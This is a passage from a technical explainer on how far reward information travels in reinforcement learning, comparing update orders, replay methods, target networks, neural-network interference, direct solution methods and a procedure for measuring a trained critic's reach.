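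An older experiment favoured shorter target-network update periods. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN-like agents on mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a good route takes about 125 steps, much longer than in the GridWorld. The car's movement isn't random. The table shows the average return per episode over 500 episodes for agents with 20-step returns.

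| Method | Copy every 500 steps | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −152 | −154 | −161 |
| Tree Backup | −194 | −243 | −339 |

Long periods between target network updates hurt Tree Backup far more than 20-step Q-learning. At each of the 20 steps, Tree Backup uses the target network's estimates for the actions the agent didn't take, so its targets depend more on old values.

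Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton also varied the return length while copying the weights to the target network every 1,000 steps. One-step Q-learning averaged 1,155 steps per episode over the first 50 episodes, or about 58,000 steps and 58 copies in total. That is too few copies to carry information from the goal back along a 125-step route. With 20-step returns, the average was 305 steps per episode, so there were only about 15 copies, but they could carry information back about 300 steps.

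## Choosing the order of updates to carry reward back faster

So far, each sweep has updated all states at once or in the order an agent visits them. On a chain of d states with α = 1 and all values starting at zero, correcting every value this way takes d passes, or d² updates. A single pass that starts next to the reward and works backward needs only d updates.

Drawing states independently at random takes as many updates on average as going forward, as with uniform replay. Shuffled sweeps, which visit every state once in random order, do slightly better. Each sweep is certain to update the next state in line for reward information. It updates the next two in the right order with probability 1/2, the next three with probability 1/6, and so on. The average advance per sweep is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = e − 1, or about 1.72 states.

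| Order of updates on a chain of 100 states, α = 1 | Updates until every value is correct |
|---|---|
| One backward pass | 100 |
| Shuffled sweeps | about 5,800 |
| Independent random draws | 10,000 on average |
| Forward passes | 10,000 |

*Topological Experience Replay* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the reverse order is best in any environment without cycles. If the agent can return to earlier states, the best order depends on the paths the best policy would take, which the learner doesn't know until it has finished learning. Practical methods therefore have to guess a good order from experience.

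### Small step sizes remove most of the gain

With α below 1, a backward pass is much less effective. Let pₖ(d) again be the share of its correct value that the state at distance d holds after k passes. A backward pass updates distance d − 1 just before distance d, so the target already contains the new value:

pₖ(d) = (1 − α)pₖ₋₁(d) + αpₖ(d − 1)

The recursion for forward passes was the same except that it ended in pₖ₋₁(d − 1). We can again think of a series of independent trials that each succeed with probability α. A success moves the reward information back one state within the same pass, and a failure leaves it where it is until the next pass. The share pₖ(d) is the probability that the dth success comes before the kth failure.

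To check this, consider the first trial. If it succeeds, the rest must include d − 1 successes before the kth failure, which has probability pₖ(d − 1). If it fails, one failure is used up, and the probability is pₖ₋₁(d). Weighting these by α and 1 − α gives the recursion. The dth success comes before the kth failure exactly when the first k + d − 1 trials include at least d successes, so

Vₖ(d) = γ^(d−1) × P(at least d successes in k + d − 1 trials)

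With backward passes, the estimate reaches half the correct value when α(k + d − 1) is about d, which means k is about d/α − d + 1 passes. Forward passes need about d/α. Working backward saves about d − 1 passes whatever the step size, which is a small part of the total when α is small.

| Step size | Forward passes for a reach of 100 | Backward passes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
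| 0.9 | about 111 | about 12 | 89% |
| 0.5 | about 200 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | about 900 | 10% |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | about 9,900 | 1% |

After the first backward pass, the state at distance d holds only αᵈ of its correct value. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) avoids this exponential decay by setting α = 1 within each replayed episode. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, but if outcomes are random, each value then depends on whatever happened in the latest episode.

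A learner can also keep a small step size by finishing with one state before moving to the next. At α = 0.1, 48 updates in a row close 99.4% of the gap between a state's value and its target. Making 48 updates at distance 1, then 48 at distance 2 and so on gives the state at distance 100 half its correct value after 4,800 updates. By comparison, the 900 backward passes in the table make 90,000 updates to those 100 states. Using a fresh sample for each of the 48 updates also averages out some of the noise. However, this method requires knowing which state to update and for how long.

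### Prioritized sweeping

Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, introduced an algorithm that finds a good order by following changes in value backward. After each real transition, it works as follows:

1. Update a model of the environment. The estimated probability of moving from one state to another is the share of visits to the first that led to the second.
2. Put the state the agent has just left at the top of a priority queue.
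3. Take the top state off the queue, recompute its value from the model, and note the size of the change, Δ.
4. Look up the state's predecessors, which are all the states from which the agent has moved there. Give each one a priority of Δ times the estimated probability of that move, unless it is already in the queue with a higher priority.
5. Go back to step 3, until the queue is empty or the algorithm has made a fixed number of backups.

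On the five-state chain, the first arrival at the reward changes the value of S5, which puts S4 in the queue. The change to S4 then puts S3 in the queue, and so on, so five backups correct the whole chain. Each backup averages over all the outcomes in the model, so the algorithm doesn't need a small step size and keeps the full benefit of working backward.

Many versions also ignore priorities below a threshold, which saves computation but further limits how far back reward information travels. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) uses a default threshold of 0.01. On a long chain with a reward of 1 and α = 1, the changes shrink by a factor of γ per step, so the updates stop after about 44 states at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. The paper's algorithm also halves the priority for each simulated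 step to limit the effect of model errors. At γ = 0.9, this reduces how far the updates reach after one real transition from about 44 states to about six.

*Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson's conference version of the work, includes an experiment on a prediction task with 500 states. Sixteen of these ended the episode, and each of the 16 was either white or black. The learner had to estimate, for each state, the probability that the episode would end in a white one. After 300 seconds of computing, the typical error was 0.021 for prioritized sweeping, 0.079 for TD learning, and 0.23 for a method that solved the whole model again after every observation. TD learning made poor use of each observation, while the full solution was so slow that it had processed only about 1,000 observations by then.

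In the other tasks, an agent had to find the shortest path through a maze or move a rod through a cluttered space by sliding and turning it. The main comparison was with Dyna, which also learns a model but makes its extra backups at randomly chosen states. Both methods made 10 backups per observation in the mazes and 100 in the rod task, and both encouraged the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

| Observations needed to learn the task | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
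|---|---|---|
| Maze with 117 states | 900 | 1,200 |
| Maze with 605 states | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| Maze with 4,528 states | 245,000 | 59,000 |
| The same maze, with half of all actions corrupted at random | 310,000 | 200,000 |
| Rod task, up to 15,000 states | 55,000 | 14,000 |

The order of updates mattered more in the larger mazes, where the reward was further away. It mattered less when actions were unreliable, probably because the agent then needed many observations just to learn the model. In the rod task, plain Q-learning didn't get a quarter of the way to the goal in 200,000 steps.

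Moore and Atkeson also raised the number of backups per observation in the rod task from 100 to 2,000. Dyna then needed only 21,000 observations but took almost twice as long to compute. Prioritized sweeping improved only from 14,000 observations to 13,500 and took no extra time. Its 100 well-chosen backups per observation had already carried reward information about as far back as the observations allowed.

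### Replaying the most surprising transitions

Prioritized sweeping needs a table of states and a list of each state's predecessors, which an agent that sees only images doesn't have. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) keeps the idea of favoring large errors but doesn't need a model. The agent stores the size of each transition's last TD error in the replay buffer and replays transitions with large errors more often.

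"Prioritized Experience Replay" demonstrates the benefit of choosing the order of updates on an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. Each of n states has one right action, which leads to the next state, and one wrong action, which ends the episode. The last right action gives a reward of 1. The replay buffer holds the transitions from running all 2ⁿ possible action sequences, only one of which succeeds. With n = 16, the buffer holds 131,070 transitions, and only one contains the reward.

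With uniform replay and α = 1, carrying that reward to the start would take about 262,000 draws on average, compared with 16 in the best order. Half of the 262,000 draws are spent finding the rewarded transition for the first time. The next transition back is twice as common in the buffer, so it takes half as many draws to find, and so on. The gap is therefore exponential in this task mainly because successes are rare in the buffer. On the chain in the first table, where every transition occurs equally often, a good order reduces the number of draws only from d² to d.

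The experiments used a step size of 1/4 and between 2 and 16 states. Replaying the transition with the largest stored TD error took far fewer updates than uniform replay, by several orders of magnitude on the larger problems. An oracle that always picked the most useful transition needed even fewer.

TD error is an imperfect guide to which transitions to replay next. If all values start at zero, every unrewarded transition has a TD error of zero and goes to the bottom of the queue, so Schaul and colleagues had to start from small random values. The stored errors also go out of date. When a state's value rises, the TD errors of the transitions leading into it rise too, but the buffer keeps their old, small errors until the agent replays them. Prioritized sweeping handles this by raising the priority of predecessors. Schaul and colleagues describe a similar addition to their method, which adds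 each replayed transition's TD error to the priority of the transition before it.

Transitions with random rewards keep producing large TD errors even after the agent has learned everything it can from them. To avoid replaying a few of them endlessly, the agent picks transitions at random, with probabilities that rise with the TD error. It then gives smaller updates to the ones it picks most often, to correct for the uneven sampling.

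On 49 Atari games, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of human level. With Double DQN, a stronger baseline, it raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and the prioritized agent matched the baseline's final median after 38% of the training time. These gains may have little to do with how reward information spreads early in training. When Lee and colleagues compared agents after 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual training, prioritized replay had a median of 40.9% and DQN had 40.4%.

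### Replaying whole episodes backward

A stored episode already lists predecessors, because its transitions are in order. Episodic backward update, the method of Lee and colleagues, replays a whole episode from its last transition to its first. In their small example, an agent wanders through four states in five steps and receives a reward at the end. The agent learns the best path with five backward updates. With uniform replay, it needs more than 40 updates before it is nearly certain to have learned that path.

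*ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) tested backward order separately from other changes by making RandomizedQ update each episode backward instead of forward. RandomizedQ is a tabular method that explores by randomizing its step sizes. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy's reward is 0 and an optimal policy's is 100.

| Method | Combination lock, 5 steps per episode | Chain of 20 states, 50 steps per episode |
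|---|---|---|
| RandomizedQ | 9.5 ± 11.0 | 21.8 ± 1.1 |
| With backward updates | 21.6 ± 16.0 | 43.9 ± 1.9 |
| With lower starting values | 47.4 ± 16.6 | 47.0 ± 3.4 |
| With faster updates and no resets | 57.4 ± 1.3 | 20.7 ± 1.1 |
| With all three (ReversedQ) | 78.8 ± 0.8 | 61.8 ± 2.2 |

Updating in backward order doubled the score on the chain. On the combination lock, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain could be due to chance. Reward information also has little distance to travel in a five-step episode. In both tasks, starting from less optimistic values helped at least as much as changing the order.

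The backward formula suggests why order made such a difference on the chain. One of the method's two sets of estimates uses step sizes that average about (H + 1)/(H + 1 + N), where H is the episode length and N is the number of earlier visits. With 50-step episodes, this average starts near 1 and is still about one half after 50 visits, so step sizes stay large for just the period in which backward order saves most.

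Replaying one episode at a time still misses some predecessors. If two episodes reach the same state by different routes, a backward pass through one doesn't update the states that are only on the other route. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (Karimpanal and Bouffanais, 2017) joins episodes that cross. When the agent's recent path meets an older path that led to a high reward, the method connects the start of the recent path to the end of the older one and replays the combined sequence backward.

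Hong and colleagues extend backward updating to the whole replay buffer. Their method, topological experience replay, stores transitions as a graph in which each state links to all its observed predecessors. Updates begin at states where episodes ended and spread backward one layer at a time. On a chain task with pre-recorded random episodes, the method learned the best policy after 30 updates. Episodic backward update took about twice as many, and neither uniform nor prioritized replay succeeded within 100.

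### How a target network blocks a backward pass

All of these gains depend on each update using the value that the previous update just changed. A frozen target network prevents this because the targets come from an old copy of the values. In a table, the order of updates between one copy and the next therefore makes no difference. A backward pass through a 100-step episode carries reward information back only one step per copy, as a forward pass would.

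Rotinov (2019), in *Reverse Experience Replay*, says that a target network would cancel the effect of replaying in reverse, so his agent doesn't use one. The agent fills part of each batch with transitions 300 steps apart, and later batches move further back in time from each of these points. On mountain car, it was competitive with DQN and did better than Double DQN, the only one of the three with a target network. On the Atari game Breakout, with a buffer a tenth of the usual size, it scored higher on average than an agent with ordinary replay. The evidence is weak, since the mountain car results average only three runs and the reverse agent had a higher learning rate than the others.

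Lee and colleagues keep the target network but copy its estimates for the sampled episode into a temporary table. In one step, they run the backward pass on this table and then train the network on the resulting targets. Each updated table entry is a weighted average of the new target and the old estimate, where the new target has weight β, between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the method uses ordinary one-step targets, and at β = 1 reward information crosses the whole episode at once.

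To see how far it travels at values in between, suppose the network matches its targets before each copy. On the chain, the share of the correct value after n periods is

pₙ(d) = βpₙ(d − 1) + (1 − β)pₙ₋₁(d − 1)

Each step back therefore has probability 1−β of having to wait for the next copy, so n copies carry reward information back about n/(1−β) steps. That is two steps per copy at β = 0.5 and ten at β = 0.9.

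Lee and colleagues trained agents on 49 Atari games for 10 million frames, or about 625,000 updates. If the target period of 10,000 is measured in updates, as in DQN's own settings, the target network was copied only about 62 times. One-step targets could then have carried reward back at most 62 steps, less than the discount horizon of 100, while β = 0.5 would have raised that limit to about 125. If the period is measured in agent steps, the network was copied 250 times, and both limits exceed the discount horizon.

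| Agent | Frames | Mean score, % of human level | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134 | 40 |
| Backward update, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 254 | 52 |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 10 million | 276 | 64 |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 20 million | 348 | 93 |
| DQN | 200 million | 241 | 94 |

A few games with very high scores, such as Video Pinball, raise the means a lot, so the medians are more informative. After 10 million frames, the backward method with β = 0.5 beat DQN in 33 of the 49 games and took about 10% more computing time. The adaptive version beat DQN in 39 games, but it trains 11 networks with different values of β on the same data, so it saves experience but not computation.

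Topological replay does well even with an ordinary target network. Hong and colleagues copied the weights to the target network every 1,000 updates in Minigrid, a set of small navigation tasks, and every 10,000 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their method learned faster than uniform, prioritized and episodic backward replay in both. The order of updates can't matter much between copies, so the gain probably comes from which transitions the method selects. Uniform replay often misses a particular transition between two copies. Topological replay always starts its search at the goal, so it draws the transitions near the goal far more often, and fewer copies fail to carry reward information further back.

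A similar explanation fits introspective experience replay (Kumar and Nagaraj, 2022), which finds the transitions with the largest TD errors and trains on the run of transitions just before each one. The network updates on the whole run as a single batch. In a table, such an update would move reward information back only one step. The method changes which transitions the agent trains on but hardly changes their order.

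Kumar and Nagaraj illustrate this with a 40-position corridor with a reward at one end. Uniform replay and plain reverse replay rarely sampled the reward. Picking only the transitions with the largest TD errors sampled the area around the reward heavily but undersampled part of the route from the start. Taking the transitions before each large error covered the whole route.

Their method had the best score in 11 of 13 environments, ahead of uniform replay, prioritized replay and a method that relabels failed attempts with new goals. Each score is the average of the best three of five runs, so it leaves out the two worst runs, including any that failed. In some environments the method also mixed in uniform samples or relabelled goals. Without these additions, it would have had the best score in only five of the 13. Its score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, drops from 3,205 to 506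 without them, compared with 3,073 for uniform replay. Also without the additions, training on the transitions before each large error beat training on those after it in 10 of the 13 environments.

### Correlated samples, overestimation and the need for a model

With a neural network, an update that raises one state's estimate tends to raise those of similar neighbouring states too. A backward pass then takes a maximum over the raised estimates to compute its next target, which raises the estimate of the state it updates next. Errors can therefore travel back along an episode as quickly as reward information does.

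Lee and colleagues observed this at β = 1 in the Atari games Breakout and Gopher, where the estimates rose far above the returns the agent received. At β = 0.5 the problem mostly disappeared. In their maze experiments, where neighbouring states looked quite different, β = 1 worked best. In Breakout, the adaptive agent tended to use values near 1 early in training, when rewards were rare, and about 0.5 later. When transitions are random, their convergence proof also requires a small enough β, because a maximum over single lucky outcomes would otherwise favour the wrong action.

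Hong and colleagues found that in Sokoban, episodic backward update learned more slowly than uniform replay and produced average values above the highest possible return. They also tried to compensate for poor update order with more computation, raising the number of updates per step for the other replay methods from 0.25 to 1 and then 2. This didn't help consistently and also inflated the values.

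Methods that replay experience backward usually mix in samples chosen another way. Rotinov draws nearly half of each batch at random because reverse replay alone was unstable. In Kumar and Nagaraj's experiments, pure reverse replay scored 206 on Hopper, against 3,073 for uniform replay. Topological replay takes half of each batch from prioritized replay in Minigrid and 10 to 20% in Sokoban, partly because a search from the goal never updates states with no recorded path to the goal. Mixing leaves less of each batch for carrying reward information back, and in Sokoban too much of it made learning fail.

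Backward methods also need information that may not be available. Episodic backward update needs complete episodes. Topological replay needs the agent to revisit exactly the same states, or its graph splits into separate episodes. The method also assumes that the task is to reach a final state. On four Atari games that don't fit this assumption, it did about as well as the other methods.

Prioritized sweeping needs a model that predicts which states lead to a given state. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that the correct prediction depends on the agent's policy, since a predecessor the agent used to visit often may become rare. Learned models also produce states that can't occur. Real experience never corrects the values of these states, so those values can be arbitrary, and a real state that bootstraps from one of them inherits the error. Simulating backward from a real state avoids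 this problem on the first step, because the target uses the real state's value. On the second step back, a one-step target would use a simulated state's value, so Aminmansour and colleagues add up the simulated rewards along the way and always bootstrap from the real state where the simulation began. With imperfect models, this method kept working in a test environment where the other versions of Dyna failed.

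## Allowing for generalisation between states and for direct solution

The counts so far are for a value function stored as a table. In a neural network, the shared weights let an update at one state change the values of others, including states that no chain of backups has reached. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value* (2024) calls these side effects "churn" and notes that most methods ignore them. Because of them, the tabular counts are not upper limits on how far a network can carry reward information. Some other methods, instead of working in sweeps, solve for every value at once or join long stretches of experience.

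### One weight for a whole chain

Generalisation between states is most extreme when a single weight w is the value estimate for every state. On the five-state chain with α = 1, the first update at S5 raises w from 0 to 1, so all five values become 1. In a table, S1's value would have stayed at 0 until the fifth sweep.

An agent can't use these values to find the reward, because near and far states look equally good. The values are also wrong. Every update at S1 to S4 multiplies w by 0.9, and every update at S5 pulls it back towards 1. With a small step size and a chain of n states, w settles at about

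w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ))

For the five-state chain, w is 0.71, while the true values run from 0.66 to 1. On a chain of 1,000 states at γ = 0.99, w is 0.09, which gives the state next to the reward 9% of its correct value and the furthest state about 2,000 times its correct value. The half-value test is absurd here because the 170 states nearest the reward fail and the other 830 pass.

Milder sharing can be useful. Suppose each block of ten neighbouring states on a long chain shares one weight, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. Nine of the ten updates in a block bootstrap from the block's own weight and hardly change it. The tenth, at the edge nearer the reward, moves the weight 10% of the way towards the next block's value. A table would also close 10% of the gap per sweep, but each shared weight covers ten states. After 1,000 sweeps the reach is about 1,000 steps instead of 100, and only the detail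 within each block is lost.

### Leakage across walls

The blocks work because neighbouring states on a chain have similar values. But states that look alike can have very different values, and then sharing between them does harm. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the "generalization dilemma".

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, studied an agent that wanders at random through a two-dimensional space with walls and a few reward areas. The network received only the agent's coordinates, so its inputs were almost identical for two points on either side of a wall. They trained it on 100 recorded walks at γ = 0.99 and compared its value estimates with average returns over 1,000 simulated walks from each point on a grid.

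In one map, a wall separates a room with a reward from a room without one, where values should be zero. Monte Carlo training gave wrong values only in a narrow strip along the wall. TD training produced a similar error at the wall, but bootstrapping spread it through much of the room without the reward.

The paper also works out how far such an error travels in a simple case. Take a row of states whose true values are all zero, and suppose the network can't avoid giving the first one a value of e. From every other state, the agent moves one place away from the first state with probability p < ½ and one place towards it with probability q = 1 − p. At s steps from the first state, TD learning settles on a value of e × rˢ, where

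r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²))/(2pγ)

With p = 0.4, the error halves about every 2 steps at γ = 0.9, every 15 at 0.99 and every 140 at 0.999. A higher discount factor gives distant rewards more weight, but it also spreads a local mistake further.

Better inputs reduced the problem. When Penedones and colleagues transformed the coordinates by hand to move the two sides of each wall apart, TD learning produced sharp boundaries. They also used inputs that a network had learned from the recorded walks, for example by predicting how many steps separate two points, and these gave part of the improvement.

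### How far updates spread in trained networks

To a first approximation, an update at state A changes the value of state B by

α × (TD error at A) × ∇V(A)·∇V(B)

where ∇V(A) lists how much each weight affects the value of A. The last product is 0 for any two different states in a table and 1 for every pair in the single-weight chain. Researchers call this influence interference, whether it helps or harms.

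Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how an update at one state affected states up to 30 steps before and after it in three Atari games. When the network learned from fixed, accurate targets, an update also reduced the error at states up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning targets, this reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance, and with some optimisers the error at nearby states rose slightly. The researchers conclude that Q-learning leads networks to memorise, somewhat like a lookup table. Gradients at neighbouring states were more alike when training relied less on bootstrapping, with λ close to 1.

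Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the value error into patterns across states. Each pattern has a number λᵢ (unrelated to the λ above) that is near 1 if the pattern changes little from one step to the next and near −1 if it flips sign at every step. In tabular TD learning, each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−t(1−γλᵢ)), where t is training time. At γ = 0.99, a uniform error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and an alternating one at 1.99, about 200 times faster. Monte Carlo learning shrinks both at the same rate.

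TD learning therefore fits sharp local differences first and the overall level last. In a network, fitting sharp differences early discourages generalisation. Lyle and colleagues found that, on tasks with frequent rewards, TD-trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random weights.

These findings make the tabular counts more credible for deep TD learning than one would expect from the shared weights alone. But they concern the effect of single updates, and a training run makes millions, so even a weak spillover could carry value a long way.

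Interference can also erase what a network has learned. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a DQN agent in one room, then moved it to a second room where the best route ran in the opposite direction. The agent's performance in the first room collapsed, even though its input included the room number. A linear agent with separate features for each room kept its performance in the first room.

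In two simple control tasks, Liu and colleagues measured harmful interference as the amount by which updates raised the average squared TD error on stored transitions. Among 360 agents with target networks, those with more interference had larger drops in performance. Agents without target networks had more interference and were often unstable.

Liu and colleagues found more interference in wider networks, but Bengio and colleagues found less in larger ones. Liu's group measured only increases in squared TD error, while Bengio's group measured the gradient product, whatever its effect.

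### Solving for all the values at once

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one per state. Let R list the expected reward in each state, and let P hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Then V = R + γPV, which gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this solution is unique. Computing it directly gives the full discounted horizon in one operation.

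In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 on the twentieth step, one solve gives the far action its correct value of 3.77, whereas value iteration needed 20 sweeps. But the corridor makes this easy because it offers no choices. In general, finding the best policy this way requires policy iteration, in which the agent repeatedly solves for the values of its current policy and switches to the actions that now look best.

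Suppose every corridor state also had an exit worth 1, and the starting policy always took it. After the first solve, only the last state would switch to going forward, because going forward from any earlier state still leads to an exit one step later. Each later round would switch one more state. Exact evaluation accounts for all future reward under the current policy, but that policy may never reach the distant reward.

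Least-squares TD (LSTD) applies the same idea to recorded transitions. It describes each state by a list of features x and estimates its value as a weighted sum w·x. It then solves

[Σ x(x − γx′)ᵀ] w = Σ x r

where the sums run over the transitions and x′ describes the next state. *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (2013) presents it as an approximate way of computing (I − γP)⁻¹R. There is no step size and no chain of updates to wait for.

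LSTD doesn't remove leakage, though. With one feature shared by the whole five-state chain, the equation becomes 1.4w = 1, so w is again 0.71. LSTD solves directly for the answer that small TD updates would eventually reach. Penedones and colleagues add that LSTD needs more memory than ordinary TD learning and works only for values that are linear in the weights. With a million features, the matrix would have 10¹² entries.

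### Covering 1,024 steps with ten factors

Starting from zero, k sweeps for a fixed policy give the sum of (γP)ᵗR for t from 0 to k − 1. If k is a power of two, the sum of the matrices factorises:

I + γP + (γP)² + … + (γP)^(2ᵐ−1) = (I + γP)(I + (γP)²)(I + (γP)⁴) … (I + (γP)^(2^(m−1)))

Multiplying the first two factors gives the powers of γP from 0 to 3, and each further factor doubles the number of terms, so ten factors cover 1,024 steps. Squaring γP repeatedly gives (γP)², (γP)⁴ and so on, and nine squarings produce all the powers needed. Multiplying R by each factor in turn then gives exactly the values after 1,024 sweeps.

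Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) analyse a related update in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*. If a matrix M accounts for all paths of up to n steps, replacing it with 2M − M(I − γP)M extends it to paths of up to 2n + 1 steps. Starting from M = I, ten updates cover paths of 0 to 1,023 steps, the same 1,024 terms.

Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less work. The table gives the number of multiplications for 1,000 states when every state can lead to every other. A sweep takes a million, multiplying two matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion, and solving the equations takes about a third of a billion.

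| Method, fixed policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | Successive rounds at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps, to 1% of the largest value | 44 million | 4.6 billion | 4,603 |
| Repeated squaring, to at least the same accuracy | 5 billion | 12 billion | 13 |
| Linear solve, exact | 0.33 billion | 0.33 billion | – |

Squaring takes more arithmetic than sweeps at both discount factors. Its advantage is that it needs few rounds, because a computer can do most of the work within a matrix product in parallel. If each state leads to only five others, a sweep takes 5,000 multiplications, and 4,603 sweeps take 23 million. Sweeps then take much less arithmetic than squaring, which gradually fills the matrix with nonzero entries unless the environment has a special structure.

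### Joining path segments

Repeated squaring requires a fixed policy. Tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal allow a similar doubling for the best policy. Let V(s, g) be the value of reaching goal g from state s, with a reward that counts as γᵈ if the shortest route takes d steps. If nothing is random, going through an intermediate state w can't beat the shortest route, so

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

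with equality when w lies on a shortest route. An update that sets V(s, g) to the largest such product joins two known segments into one. Starting from single steps, it can cover 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and 1,024 after ten rounds.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) made this work for simulated robots. Searching all states for the best w would favour those whose values the network overestimates, so the method picks w at random from the recorded path between s and g. It also penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high, as a softer substitute for taking the maximum. With random splits, the number of rounds still grows only logarithmically on average.

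*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) keeps the products but controls the order of training. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly cuts a recorded path in half until only single steps remain, then trains on the shortest pieces first. DCRL uses the product along the recorded route, with no maximum. A separate n-step TD term finds shorter routes by combining different recordings. The table gives the paper's success rates, in per cent, on five long tasks: one maze for a humanoid robot, two button puzzles and two block-moving tasks.

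| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 4×5 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 4×6 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 33 | 45 | 64 |

Transitive RL did far better than one-step TD in the maze and puzzles but only about as well as n-step TD. Its main practical advantage there is that it has no n to tune. DCRL did better than both, and its training order seems to be the main reason. In the maze, training on long segments before short ones cut its success rate from 93% to 18%, while splitting segments at random points instead of the middle left it almost unchanged at 92%. A method that plans through intermediate goals still did best on the cubes, with 74% and 15%.

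The n-step result is also evidence of generalisation. In Park and colleagues' maze setup, training draws about a billion samples from a dataset of about a billion transitions, or about one sweep. If the values were stored in a table, one sweep in random order would carry reward information back by only one or two bootstraps, perhaps 200 steps at n = 100. The tasks take up to 3,000 steps, so value must be spreading between similar states in different recordings through the network's weights.

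The doubling that DCRL gets from joining segments applies only within a recording. Between recordings, its n-step term still moves value n steps at a time. With n = 1 or 5, DCRL did no better than n-step TD. Park and colleagues also leave open whether the approach can extend to tasks with general rewards.

Random transitions cause a more basic error. In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) prove that the exact joining update reaches its final values in about log₂(L) iterations, where L is the length of the longest shortest route, but that these values are correct only if every random transition turns out in the agent's favour. In their example, a teleporter sends the agent with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to one ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 the correct value is 0.938, but the update gives 0.980. If the second destination were a dead end, the correct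 value would be 0.49 and the update would still give 0.980.

Their remedy adds a one-step TD target, which averages over outcomes and also covers pairs of states that never appear in the same recording. Where both targets exist, the method trains on the larger one, so adding the TD target can't by itself lower a joined value that is too optimistic. Any correction has to come from the other changes, which include training on goals drawn from the whole dataset and giving less weight to lucky outcomes.

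| Average success, % | Transitive RL | GTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Four mazes with random teleporters | 32.5 | 42.2 |
| Five tasks with only short recordings to combine | 9.8 | 35.2 |
| Ten standard tasks without randomness | 55.2 | 72.7 |

The largest gain came when the agent had to combine short recordings, which is mainly a problem of missing targets. For pairs without targets, GTRL falls back on one-step backups, so value still moves one step at a time unless the network generalises it.

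## Checking a trained critic: slow propagation or accumulated error

A neural network's shared weights can make its reach longer or shorter than the tabular counts suggest, so the only way to know the reach is to measure it. The network is usually a critic, a learned value function used to train a separate policy.

Wrong values far from a reward have two common causes. One is slow propagation, where information about the reward has not yet reached those states. The other is accumulated error, where the information has reached them but every bootstrap along the way has added a small error. More training fixes slow propagation but may not reduce accumulated error, so it matters which one is causing a critic's wrong values.

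### Measuring the reach

1. Record episodes under the current policy and note each state's distance d from the reward.
2. Run the policy many times from states at several distances and average the discounted returns. These Monte Carlo averages estimate the true values without any bootstrapping.
3. Plot the critic's prediction, as a share of the Monte Carlo average, against d.
4. Change the distant reward by a known amount in the stored data. Retrain the critic from the same initial weights, with the same policy, the same batches and the same number of updates.
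5. Divide the change in each prediction by the change in the reward, and plot the result next to γ^(d−1), the share that discounting should leave.

The critic's reach ends at the distance d where the measured change in its prediction drops below half of γ^(d−1). For example, if γ is 0.99 and a reward 100 steps away goes up by 1, the prediction should rise by 0.37. If it does, only the discount limits the critic's reach. If it rises by only 0.02, the limit comes from training.

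Steps 1 to 3 take much less compute than retraining, but high starting values and overestimates can distort their results, as in the earlier examples. Retraining removes this problem because only the reward changes. The policy also has to stay fixed, since a different policy has different true values.

Noise affects both comparisons. In the earlier example where the far reward was 100 with probability 0.1, the discounted returns from the start have a standard deviation of about 11, so estimating their mean to within about 0.5 takes about 500 episodes. Retraining a network with different random batches can also change its predictions more than altering the reward does, so it is worth retraining several times with the original reward to measure that variation.

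In tasks with a negative reward at every step, comparing values with returns can overestimate how far information has moved back from the goal. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 1 and all values start at zero. If information has moved back K steps, a state at distance d from the goal has the correct value, −d, when d is at most K, and every state further away has a value of −K. A state at distance 2K therefore has half its correct value even though no information from the goal has reached it, so the comparison would put the reach at 2K. Changing the reward at the goal gives the correct reach, K.

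### Why a low TD error is not enough

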